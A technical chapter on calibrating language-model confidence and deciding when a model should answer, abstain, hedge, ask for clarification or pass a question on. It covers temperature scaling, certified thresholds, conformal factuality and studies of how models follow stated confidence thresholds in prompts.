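A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. As *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) explains, the developer chooses the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood (the sum of $-\log p$ for the correct options) on labelled examples. Suppose a model gives a P(True) of 0.9 to every answer on a set of held-out questions, but only 75% of the answers are right. A P(True) of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of $\ln 9$ between the logits of True and False. The best temperature is 2, because it halves the gap to $\ln 3$, which corresponds to 0.75. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that temperature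 scaling was the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective.

Temperature scaling needs a logit for each option. P(True) has two, but agreement among samples and average log-probability have none. For such scores the developer can use logistic scaling, also known as Platt scaling after John Platt, who proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines. It turns any score $s$ into

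$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}},$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to graded answers by the same criterion. The two constants that Terven and colleagues fitted to P(True) are an example. For agreement among ten samples, suppose the fit gives $a = 4$ and $b = -1$. Five matching samples then mean a 73% chance of being correct, six mean 80% and ten mean 95%. With a threshold of 0.75, the system answers when at least six samples match.

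The constant $b$ can correct an error that a temperature cannot. If P(True) stays at 0.5 even though 75% of the answers are right, the logit gap is zero, and dividing it by any temperature still gives zero. Setting $b$ to $\ln 3$ raises the probability to 0.75.

Logistic scaling keeps answers in the same order as long as $a$ is positive, so AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. Temperature scaling also preserves the order when there are two options. With three or more, a new temperature can reorder questions, as it did for inputs A and B, but the fitting procedure does not optimize the order. A developer who picks the threshold by counting errors on graded answers will release the same answers with or without logistic scaling.

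Both methods also fit one curve to all questions, and a curve that is right on average can be wrong for some kinds of question. After temperature scaling, Laya had an expected calibration error of 0.045 on Brom and Weigang's Portuguese messages overall, but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small groups inflate this measure, though probably not enough to explain the whole difference. With a threshold calculated from costs, the system would decline such messages too often or too rarely.

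The data can also make calibration impossible. If the model got every held-out question right, there is no best temperature, because lowering it always improves the fit and moves the probabilities closer to 1. A temperature also cannot restore differences between answers that rounding has removed. Jev, a commercial model in the same study, reports probabilities to two decimals and gave exactly 1.00 to one option in about three quarters of its answers.

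### Thresholds with guarantees

A developer who cannot quantify the harm of mistakes may still want at most 5% of the released answers to be wrong. If the developer grades a sample of answers and chooses the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the released ones are wrong, the true error rate has about an even chance of exceeding 5%, because the search stops where the observed rate just meets the target.

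Brom and Weigang measured how often the chosen threshold misses its target error rate by drawing thousands of calibration samples of 1,000 messages each. When the target was strict enough that the model had to decline some messages, the threshold's true error rate exceeded the target in 39 to 53% of the samples. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, found that the error rate exceeded a 5% target in 49 to 73% of simulated trials with 200 graded examples.

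The remedy is to compare the target with an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a version for language models that they call CIC, for confidence-interval-based calibration. It has five steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of questions like those that users will ask. Run the model on them, record a confidence score for each answer and mark each answer right or wrong.
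2. Fix a list of $K$ candidate thresholds before looking at the marks.
3. For each candidate, count the answers it would release, $n$, and the wrong ones among them, $k$.
4. Compute an upper bound $u$ on the error rate. This is the rate at which $k$ or fewer errors in $n$ answers would have a probability of only $\delta/K$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the whole procedure fails.
5. Among the candidates whose bound is no higher than the target $\alpha$, choose the one that releases the most answers. If there is none, report that the target is out of reach.

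For $k < n$, the bound in step 4 is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = \frac{\delta}{K},$$

known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it either returns no threshold or returns one with a selective risk of at most $\alpha$. The score does not have to be a probability, because the procedure uses it only to decide which answers each candidate releases.

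The formula is simplest for one threshold and no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability of $n$ correct answers in a row would be $0.95^n$. To certify a rate below 5% with 95% confidence, this probability must be under 0.05, so

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

The developer therefore needs 59 released answers without an error. If one released answer is wrong, the number rises to 93, and if two are wrong, it rises to 124. A 1% target requires 299 answers without an error. All these figures count released answers, so a system that declines half the questions needs a calibration set about twice as large. The threshold of 0.90 released no wrong answers in the earlier set of ten, but it released only six answers, which shows only that the error rate is probably below 39%.

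The choice of bound matters a great deal for small targets. A common alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the observed error rate. It is easier to compute, but its margin is just as wide for rare errors as for common ones. In the zero-error case, it requires 600 released answers instead of 59.

### Correcting for several thresholds

A 95% bound is too low in 5% of calibration sets. A developer who tries 20 thresholds and keeps one that passes has up to 20 chances to be misled, and is more likely to keep a threshold that had few errors on the calibration set by chance. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 lowers each bound's failure rate to 0.25%, which keeps the chance that any of them fails at or below 5%. The number of answers required when there are zero errors then rises from 59 to 117.

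A fixed order of testing avoids this increase. *Learn then Test* (2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of statistical tests. In one version of the method, the developer starts with the strictest threshold, moves towards looser ones and stops at the first that fails. The procedure can end on a threshold that is too loose only if it passes the first such threshold it reaches, which has probability at most $\delta$. The developer can therefore use the full $\delta$ at every step. The developer has to skip the strictest thresholds, which may release too few answers to pass even without an error. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues), an earlier method of the same kind as CIC, also omits the correction and requires every stricter threshold to pass.

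Dong and Shinnou's theorem uses the divided $\delta$, but their experiments use the full one. They justify this by the fixed order, yet their published algorithm continues after a threshold fails and returns the last one that passes. Neither the theorem nor the fixed order justifies using the full $\delta$ with that algorithm. Brom and Weigang studied a similar search and found that the risk was small in practice. The search released more answers on average than *Learn then Test* in 128 of 190 evaluations and never released fewer. In their main comparison, it missed the target in at most 3.7% of calibration samples.

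Dong and Shinnou tested seven models, randomly splitting each dataset into calibration and test questions 100 times. The table gives their TriviaQA results for the Clopper–Pearson bound, with semantic entropy over ten samples as the confidence signal. Error rates and shares of questions answered are averages over the splits that produced a threshold.

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | 5% target: error rate / share answered | Splits with no threshold at 5% | 10% target: error rate / share answered |
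|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% / 62% | 0 | 8.8% / 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% / 72% | 0 | 9.0% / 94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% / 24% | 34 | 8.6% / 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5.7% / 30% | 99 | 8.6% / 57% |

Qwen2.5-14B has to decline 38% of the questions to reduce its error rate from 8.8% to 4.0%. It declines many more questions than it gets wrong because semantic entropy ranks some right answers as less reliable than wrong ones. For Vicuna-7B, only one split in 100 produced a threshold, and the test error at that threshold was above the target. One result could be chance, but it is also to be expected, because when thresholds are rare, they come mostly from calibration sets that happened to contain few errors. The guarantee does little to limit the error at these rare thresholds because it counts finding no threshold as a success.

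Guaranteeing a target accuracy reduces the number of messages released, and a higher target reduces it further. When Brom and Weigang set a 95% accuracy target for Jev in Portuguese, *Learn then Test* released 974 messages in 1,000, compared with 993 for a threshold chosen without a bound. At a 99% target, the figures were 338 and 848, but the threshold chosen without a bound missed the target in 39% of calibration samples, compared with 1.4% for *Learn then Test*.

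### Marginal error and selective risk

A promise of "at most 5% wrong" can refer to two different rates. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 20 and gets five of those wrong. Wrong releases make up 5% of all questions, which is the marginal error. They make up 25% of the answers shown, which is the selective risk. The two are related by

$$\text{marginal error} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}.$$

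The marginal error suits a company that wants to limit mistakes per thousand customers, including customers who get no answer. Someone reading an answer needs the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered questions. A system can always lower its marginal error by declining more questions, and one that declines every question has a marginal error of zero.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, control the marginal error. Their method, conformal abstention, gives each question a loss of 1 if the system releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, including when it abstains. With $n$ calibration questions, of which $k(\lambda)$ lead to a wrong release at threshold $\lambda$, it picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

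$$\frac{k(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 counts the next question as a wrong release. With 99 calibration questions and a 5% target, the system may release at most four wrong answers. If it releases only 20 answers at that threshold and four are wrong, the condition still holds, even though the observed selective risk is 20%.

CIC controls the selective risk. It also makes a stronger kind of promise. The basic form of conformal abstention keeps the error below the target on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so a particular set can lead to a threshold that is too loose. CIC limits how often this happens. (Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe versions with a high-probability guarantee, but these still concern the marginal error.)

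Conformal abstention can use such a simple rule because raising the threshold never adds a wrong release. Selective risk, however, can rise with the threshold. If a system releases ten answers, two of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes two correct ones, its selective risk rises from 20% to 25%. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, show that the standard guarantee therefore does not carry over to selective risk. They propose a rule that meets the target only in the limit of a very large calibration set. With a 15% target, the rule had an average selective risk of 14.3% on questions about short passages and 13.8% on medical multiple choice. It answered 46% and 59% of the questions, respectively, about six and seven percentage points more than a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality.

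Their rule assigns a loss of $1-\alpha$ to each wrong answer released and $-\alpha$ to each correct one, and requires the total loss not to exceed zero. These losses are the rewards from the start of this section with the signs reversed and $\tau = 1-\alpha$. The two approaches still give different thresholds because, as with a classifier, a limit on selective risk lets safe answers offset doubtful ones.

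These error rates all depend on how the answers are graded. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, so their guarantee covers errors as defined by that measure. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked several automatic graders by hand on 100 longer answers. A standard measure of word overlap made 45 mistakes, a variant made 13, and a language model with a suitable cutoff made four. Even with the language model, they calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the measured one, so a developer with a 5% target could have a true error rate of up to 10%.

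### A filter for misquoted scripture

*When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, ICML 2026) applied a certified threshold to a case where errors are especially serious. Language models sometimes misquote verses of the Qur'an and hadiths, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. A 2025 competition for systems that look for these errors required them to label every quoted passage, however uncertain the label.

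The researchers added the option to abstain when model outputs disagreed too much. They combined seven outputs from models of different families and measured how many disagreed with the majority on each passage. They set the cutoff for abstaining on a calibration split, using the Clopper–Pearson bound corrected for the number of thresholds they tried. The procedure needed no training.

On the competition's development set, the system reached 94% accuracy when it abstained on 44% of the passages. This corresponds to 56% coverage, a selective risk of 6%, and a marginal error of about 3.4%. Abstaining on only 14% was enough to exceed the accuracy of the leading competition entry used as a reference. That comparison is loose because the entry was scored on a test set whose labels are not public, and it had to label every passage. The 6% is an observed rate, not the certified limit, which has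 to allow for an unlucky calibration split.

For scripture, losing 44% of the labels may be acceptable, since a scholar can check the remaining passages and a false quotation does more harm than a missing one. Using several models may also catch misquotations that one model makes every time, unless most of the others make them too.

### When users ask different questions

Every guarantee in this section assumes exchangeability. A series of questions is exchangeable if every order of the same questions is equally likely, as when they are drawn independently from one source. The next user's question can then be treated as another question from the calibration set. The model and its settings must also stay the same, so a new model version or a different sampling temperature calls for a new calibration.

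The bound applies only to the mixture of questions used for calibration, so it may not hold if users start sending a different mixture. Suppose 80% of the released calibration answers concern popular subjects and are wrong 2% of the time, and 20% concern obscure ones and are wrong 17% of the time. The selective risk is 5%. If obscure subjects later make up half of the released answers, it rises to 9.5%, even with the same model and threshold. A larger calibration set from the old mixture would not prevent this increase.

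Zhou and Wang isolated this effect by calibrating on some groups of simulated data and testing on others. They allowed a failure rate of 10%. The certified thresholds exceeded their target in at most 1% of trials when all groups were mixed at random, but in 9 to 30% when the test groups were new. They saw the same pattern in a detector of AI-generated images, where failures depended almost entirely on which image generators were missing from the calibration data. With a 20% target, the threshold never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators and always failed when it included all three.

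A change of language can make a threshold just as unreliable. Brom and Weigang calibrated Jev's threshold for 95% accuracy on English messages, then applied it to the same kind of message in 51 other locales, or regional versions of a language. Accuracy met the target in eight of them. Typing errors were also enough to push accuracy below a target calibrated on clean text. These tests used fixed answer options, but confidence filters for free-text answers also transfer poorly between datasets.

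One precaution is to calibrate each known group separately and use the strictest resulting threshold for everyone. In Zhou and Wang's simulation with a 10% target, this cut the failure rate from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2% because the hardest group set the threshold and each group had few examples to certify it with. A developer who can tell which group a question belongs to can apply that group's own threshold instead, which avoids penalising the easier groups, though each group still needs at least 59 released answers of its own. Neither approach protects against failures in groups the developer did not include.

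The developer can also keep grading a random sample of live answers and set the threshold again at regular intervals. In Brom and Weigang's simulations of changing data, the guarantee held more often with this method than with the alternatives when the change made the model less accurate. Each new sample has to include some questions the system declined, because the released answers alone cannot show whether a lower threshold would now be safe.

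## Partial answers, clarifying questions and handing over

A classifier that abstains returns nothing, but a language model that is unsure can still give part of an answer or get help. Suppose someone asks "Who was John Estes?" The model takes this to mean Sleepy John Estes, the blues musician. It knows the outline of his life but is unsure about his first recording. An American football player has the same name. The system has several alternatives to declining:

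| Response | What the user gets | Better than declining when |
|---|---|---|
| Remove doubtful claims | "He was a blues singer and guitarist from Tennessee." | The rest still answers the question |
| Be less specific | "He first recorded in the late 1920s." | A rougher fact is still useful |
| State the doubt | "He probably first recorded in 1929." | The user can check it or accept the risk |
| Ask the user | "Do you mean the musician or the football player?" | The user can supply what is missing |
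| Search | An answer based on a discography | A reliable source has the answer |
| Pass it to a stronger model | That model's answer | The stronger model is likely to be right |
| Pass it to a person | A music archivist's answer | The answer is worth the archivist's time |

### Removing doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply a threshold to each claim in an answer instead of to the whole answer. Their method, conformal factuality, has five steps:

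1. Have a model write a draft and split it into short claims.
2. Score each claim. One option is to generate five more drafts and count how many support the claim.
3. Do the same for $n$ held-out drafts, and have people mark each claim true or false. For each draft, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim. The threshold has to be at least this high to remove every error from that draft.
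4. Sort the recorded scores from lowest to highest. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of answers that contain any error, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
5. Remove every claim in a new draft that scores at or below the threshold, and have a model merge the rest into prose.

Suppose the developer has nine held-out biographies. One has no false claims and counts as 0. The highest false scores in the others are 0.21, 0.34, 0.42, 0.47, 0.55, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.91. For an 80% guarantee, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. If the new draft is exchangeable with the held-out ones, its highest false score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an 80% chance of taking one of the lowest eight places, in which case the filter removes every false claim.

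The draft about Estes contains six claims:

| Claim | Score | True? | 80% guarantee | 90% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He was an American blues singer and guitarist | 0.97 | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| He came from Tennessee | 0.93 | Yes | Keep | Keep |
| He died in 1977 | 0.88 | Yes | Keep | Remove |
| He often played with Hammie Nixon | 0.76 | Yes | Keep | Remove |
| He first recorded in 1929 | 0.64 | Yes | Remove | Remove |
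| His first session was in Chicago | 0.58 | No, Memphis | Remove | Remove |

With an 80% guarantee, the filter removes the error along with one true claim. With a 90% guarantee, it uses the ninth score, 0.91, and removes three true claims. A 95% guarantee would need a tenth score, which doesn't exist, so the filter would have to remove everything. The developer needs at least 19 held-out drafts to set a threshold for that guarantee.

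### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions of each of three kinds and marking the claims by hand. These are approximate results with the score based on five extra drafts:

| Task | Answers free of errors before filtering | After filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Questions typed into a search engine | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
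| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

An answer with no claims left counts as error-free, so the guarantee limits marginal error and not selective risk. It also holds only on average over calibration sets. With 25 drafts in each set, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across sets.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on newer open models given enough reference text to answer each question. Strict guarantees still left many answers empty or uninformative. When they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. That share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the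 calibration set restored the guarantee, but the filter then left many more answers empty.

Part of the loss comes from using one threshold for every prompt. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the threshold that similar prompts need and rescales the claim scores accordingly before the final calibration. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) combines several models, calibrates by group, and reports keeping substantially more true claims than earlier conformal methods.

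### Problems with judging claims separately

A claim can depend on another claim that the filter has removed. If the draft had added that Estes recorded "Someday Baby Blues" six years after his first session, the reader could not date the song without the year of that session, 1929. In a mathematical solution, removing one step can leave the rest unsupported.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, have a model map how the claims in a solution depend on one another. Their filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything the claim depends on. On competition mathematics, about 90% of the filtered solutions were correct and properly supported, and the filter kept close to 80% of the claims. When the researchers asked the model to fill in the gaps in these partial solutions, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% at the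 strictest setting, compared with 26% when it started from claims filtered separately. However, the model that drew the maps had trouble with long solutions, and its maps for biographies made no sense.

Splitting a draft into claims can also change its meaning. *MedScore* (2025) describes medical claims that lose a condition, as when "take it with food if it upsets your stomach" becomes "take it with food". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about a man's view of government regulation, taken from a podcast about electric vehicles. A fact-checker without that context could find his views on regulating AI and wrongly mark the claim false. Adding context is also risky. In *TriQua*'s (2026) comparison, the splitting method whose claims most often made sense alone was less faithful to the original text.

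These errors may be rare in simpler material. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers about people, science and geography. One claim misstated the answer and 13 needed surrounding context. This result is reassuring for the biography of Estes, but it is weak evidence about medical advice.

An answer can mislead even when every claim left after filtering is true. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's test cases, about John Estes, GPT-4's draft listed four people of that name, with a note that more information was needed to tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the musician, so a user interested in the football player would not learn that the name was ambiguous.

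The share of claims kept is a poor measure of usefulness because claims differ in importance. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), responses to questions with a single answer averaged about 22 claims, only four of them vital. A filter could remove all four and still keep about 80% of the claims. Chen and colleagues instead measure whether the filtered answer contains enough correct information to answer the question.

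### Less specific and hedged answers

The system can make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it. If Estes first recorded in 1929, he also first recorded in the late 1920s, so the broader claim is at least as likely to be true. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, have the model write increasingly general versions of each doubtful claim and score them. The system uses the most specific version that passes the threshold.

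Suppose "1929" scores 0.64, "the late 1920s" 0.81 and "before the Second World War" 0.95. With a threshold of 0.70, the answer would give the date as "the late 1920s". For the place, "Chicago" scores 0.58, "the Midwest" 0.66 and "the United States" 0.97, so the answer would give only the United States as the place where Estes first recorded, which is true but adds little.

To measure what a vaguer claim loses, Goren and colleagues count how many known entities fit it. If $N$ is the number of people in a database and $N_c$ the number who fit claim $c$, the information in the claim is

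$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log N_c}{\log N}.$$

"Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Coverage is the share of the draft's information that is kept, and risk is the share of claims without support. Across five models, making claims less specific reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects, compared with deleting them. When the model was instead asked to revise its whole answer, risk at the same level of retained information was 11 percentage points higher on biographies and 4 points higher on the other questions.

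Without such a procedure, models may not give less specific answers. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that larger models preferred a wrong specific completion even when a correct general one was available. But *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that a developer can make a weak system look reliable by making its answers vague. Developers should therefore report both the error rate and how much detail the answers keep.

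A hedged answer keeps the detail and states the doubt. The earlier rewards were 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Suppose that a hedged answer earns 0.8 if right and loses 1 if wrong. With a probability $p$ of being right, hedging has an expected score of $1.8p - 1$, which beats declining when $p$ is above 0.56. A confident answer scores $4p - 3$ and becomes the best choice above 0.91. If the claim scores are calibrated, "probably in 1929" is worth saying with a score of 0.64. So is "probably in Chicago" with a score of 0.58, and although that claim is false, the hedge makes the error less harmful.

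### Asking the user

The remaining options bring in new information. If an option costs $k$ points and leads to a right answer with probability $q$, its expected score is $4q - 3 - k$ under the same rewards. It beats declining when

$$q > \frac{3 + k}{4}.$$

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user means the musician. Answering about him would lose at least 0.6 points on average. If a clarifying question takes time worth 0.2 points to the user and raises the chance of a right answer to 95%, asking gains 0.6 points on average. But if the user clearly means the musician and wants to know where he first recorded, a clarifying question only wastes time because the user has nothing to add.

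Sampling several answers can help distinguish the two cases. If six of ten answers describe a musician and four describe a football player, and each group agrees on the facts, the doubt is about who the user means. If all ten describe the musician but name different cities, the model is missing a fact.

Models often answer questions when they should ask for clarification. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on factual questions after removing the person or thing each question was about. The models asked for clarification on only 34% of these incomplete questions. When they did answer, 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions.

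Newer models may be more cautious. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a model placed puzzle pieces according to instructions that the researchers made progressively vaguer. With each step, the share of instructions that GPT-4.1 acted on fell by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 24 for the newer models. Holding back avoids a wrong move, but the task can't continue until someone clarifies the instruction.

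### Searching

Searching is better when the answer is written down somewhere but the model hasn't learned it, as with the city where Estes first recorded. Chen and colleagues found that reference text improved answers across models and datasets, with large gains on biographies and search-engine questions. Given a Wikipedia page about a little-known person, Qwen3-4B did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so a small model with a good source may be enough to supply a missing fact. But the test always provided the right page, and a real search for "John Estes" could return pages about the football player.

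### Passing the question to another model or a person

Handing a problem to a stronger model helps only if that model succeeds where the first one fails. In October 2026, Pishehvar and colleagues tested whether a small model's own answers can predict when this will happen. They used two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters, on 250 school mathematics problems. The small model answered each problem ten times, and the system passed the problems with the highest semantic entropy to the larger model.

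The small model was right on 37.2% of the problems and the large one on 48.4%. When the system handed 56% of the problems to the large model, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when it handed over the same number at random. The system beat the large model alone because the small model solved some problems that the large one got wrong. A perfect choice between the two models would have reached 57.2%. Both models were wrong on the remaining 42.8%, so declining those problems would have been better than giving either answer.

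These accuracies are low for school mathematics. The 256-token limit on each answer may have cut some solutions short, so the gains could differ with longer answers.

The study identifies five evaluation mistakes, most of which the researchers had first made themselves:

1. **Leaving the target unclear.** Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871 for predicting that the small model was wrong, but 0.734 for predicting that the small model was wrong and the large one right. Only the latter shows that passing the question on would help.
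2. **Ignoring obvious difficulty.** On artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.839 and 0.830 without running a model. On the school problems, entropy beat a similar measure of difficulty by 0.22.
3. **Using a test with little to gain.** On the artificial problems, a perfect choice between the models would have been only 2.1 percentage points more accurate than always using the large one.
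4. **Leaving out the cost of sampling.** If the large model costs 12 times as much per answer, ten samples plus the 56% of problems passed on cost 16.7 units per problem, while always using the large model costs 12. With five samples, the system passed on 55% of the problems, cost 11.6 units and was right 52.0% of the time.
5. **Generalising from one test.** The researchers also tried to predict the large model's success from its recorded results on similar questions. This had an AUROC of 0.908 on artificial arithmetic but 0.518 on the school problems.

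The researchers abandoned the comparison on questions about obscure people and things. In a small preliminary check, both models were wrong on 72% of these questions, mostly because both lacked the fact. The answer to such a question has to come from a search or a person. The researchers suggest adding an option to decline when neither model is likely to be right.

Whether to involve a person depends on the penalty for declining. With the rewards used here, a review that deducts more than 1 point is never worthwhile, because a right answer earns only 1. A casual question about Estes probably doesn't justify an archivist's afternoon. If a patient needs an answer and declining carries a penalty of 2 points, it is worth giving up as many as 2.96 points for a reviewer who is right 99% of the time.

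## Telling a model to apply a threshold itself

In the systems described so far, a separate program compares the confidence score with the threshold. A simpler approach is to write the threshold into the prompt, as in "answer only if you are more than 80% sure", and let the model make the comparison. Models abstain more under some prompts of this kind, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the wording, and in several tests it barely changed with the stated threshold.

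The most detailed study is *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which Kumaran, Daw and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They gave models hard factual questions from SimpleQA, each with four options. A smaller model wrote the wrong options, and some were easy to rule out, such as "Golden Gate" for a question about who won an engineering award in 2010. The models answered in four phases: without an option to abstain, with one, with altered activations, and with a stated threshold.

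### Abstaining without a stated threshold

In the first phase, GPT-4o had to answer 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling on a separate 1,000 questions. In the second phase, they added abstaining as a fifth option, and GPT-4o chose it for 56.6% of the questions. It answered 30.0% of all the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, so its accuracy on those it answered was 69.1%.

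This is a poor result given that GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions. Compared with the first phase, it gave about 34 fewer right answers per 100 questions and only 23 fewer wrong ones. The prompt may be part of the reason. It included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, along with the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". A model could therefore abstain because the prompt suggested a trick question, even if one option was clearly the most probable.

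GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain in the second. Near the middle of the range, 10 extra points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. This was roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. But confidence alone left most of the variation unexplained. Its pseudo-R², a measure that is 0 for a useless predictor and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.11.

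The researchers also estimated each model's implied threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer and to abstain. They put GPT-4o's at about 77%, but this figure is doubtful because their regression on confidence alone, with an intercept of 2.746 and a slope of −4.871, gives 56%. The estimates for the other models were 38% for Gemma 3 27B, 68% for Qwen 80B and 74% for DeepSeek 671B. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of the questions, so their conclusions apply to models that already abstain fairly often when the prompt gives them the option.

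### Steering confidence in Gemma

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it, so the researchers tested for a causal effect with activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. To raise or lower Gemma's confidence, they built the list from the margin between answering and abstaining, defined here as the calibrated probability of the best answer minus that of the fifth option.

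The researchers selected 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. In the large-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the small-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma had come close to abstaining. The researchers subtracted the small-margin group's average activations from the large-margin group's to get a high-confidence direction. Because Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, the direction could not simply reflect the difference between right and wrong answers.

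The researchers then added or subtracted this direction while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of them. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step, attributed 67% of steering's effect to a shift in probability from the abstain option to the answers. It attributed another 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained when its best answer had a given probability.

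The 67% is less informative than it looks because the test's design almost guaranteed a large share. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin was negative, and the analysis measured the shift in probability as the change in that same margin. The experiment shows that a small change to the activations can control abstention, but not whether the direction represents confidence in the answer or just a tendency to choose option 5. Steering also didn't make Gemma much better at choosing which answers to withhold. It got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered only a third of the questions, compared with 53.7% when it answered 93%.

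### How closely models follow a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right. The model was to give its answer if the estimate was above $T$% and otherwise choose option 5, which now meant asking an all-knowing model for help. The researchers raised $T$ from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. As $T$ rose, GPT-4o abstained more, and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased by about 1.1 percentage points per step.

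They then fitted an equation to each model's decisions. Leaving aside a term for the question's difficulty, the stated threshold at which a model with confidence $C$ is equally likely to answer and to abstain is

$$T_{50} = \text{shift} + \text{scale} \times C.$$

The scale is the number of points $T_{50}$ rises when the model's confidence rises by one point. The shift is a constant bias, and a negative shift makes the model abstain more. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so $T_{50}$ would always equal its confidence. For GPT-4o, the scale was 1.80 and the shift was −97.6. At 80% confidence, its $T_{50}$ is therefore 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%. If the prompt sets the threshold at 80%, GPT-4o is as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence is about 99%.

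| Model | Scale | Shift | $T_{50}$ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |

These figures, in which DeepSeek seems to follow the instruction almost perfectly, set the difficulty term to zero, which describes a question that GPT-4o never gets right. For a question of average difficulty, DeepSeek's $T_{50}$ rises to about 96% under the published coefficients, so with 80% confidence it would usually answer even if the prompt required 90%. Gemma's rises to 62%, and the other two models' values change by only a few points.

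The models also had no sharp cutoff. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, its fitted chance of abstaining was 24% at a stated threshold of 10% and 75% at a threshold of 80%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question at that threshold.

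The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on under 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. For the main experiment they chose a paraphrase that made Gemma abstain on every question at that threshold. Gemma's row in the table therefore shows results from a prompt selected for producing abstentions. A developer who tried only the original prompt would have concluded that the model does not apply thresholds.

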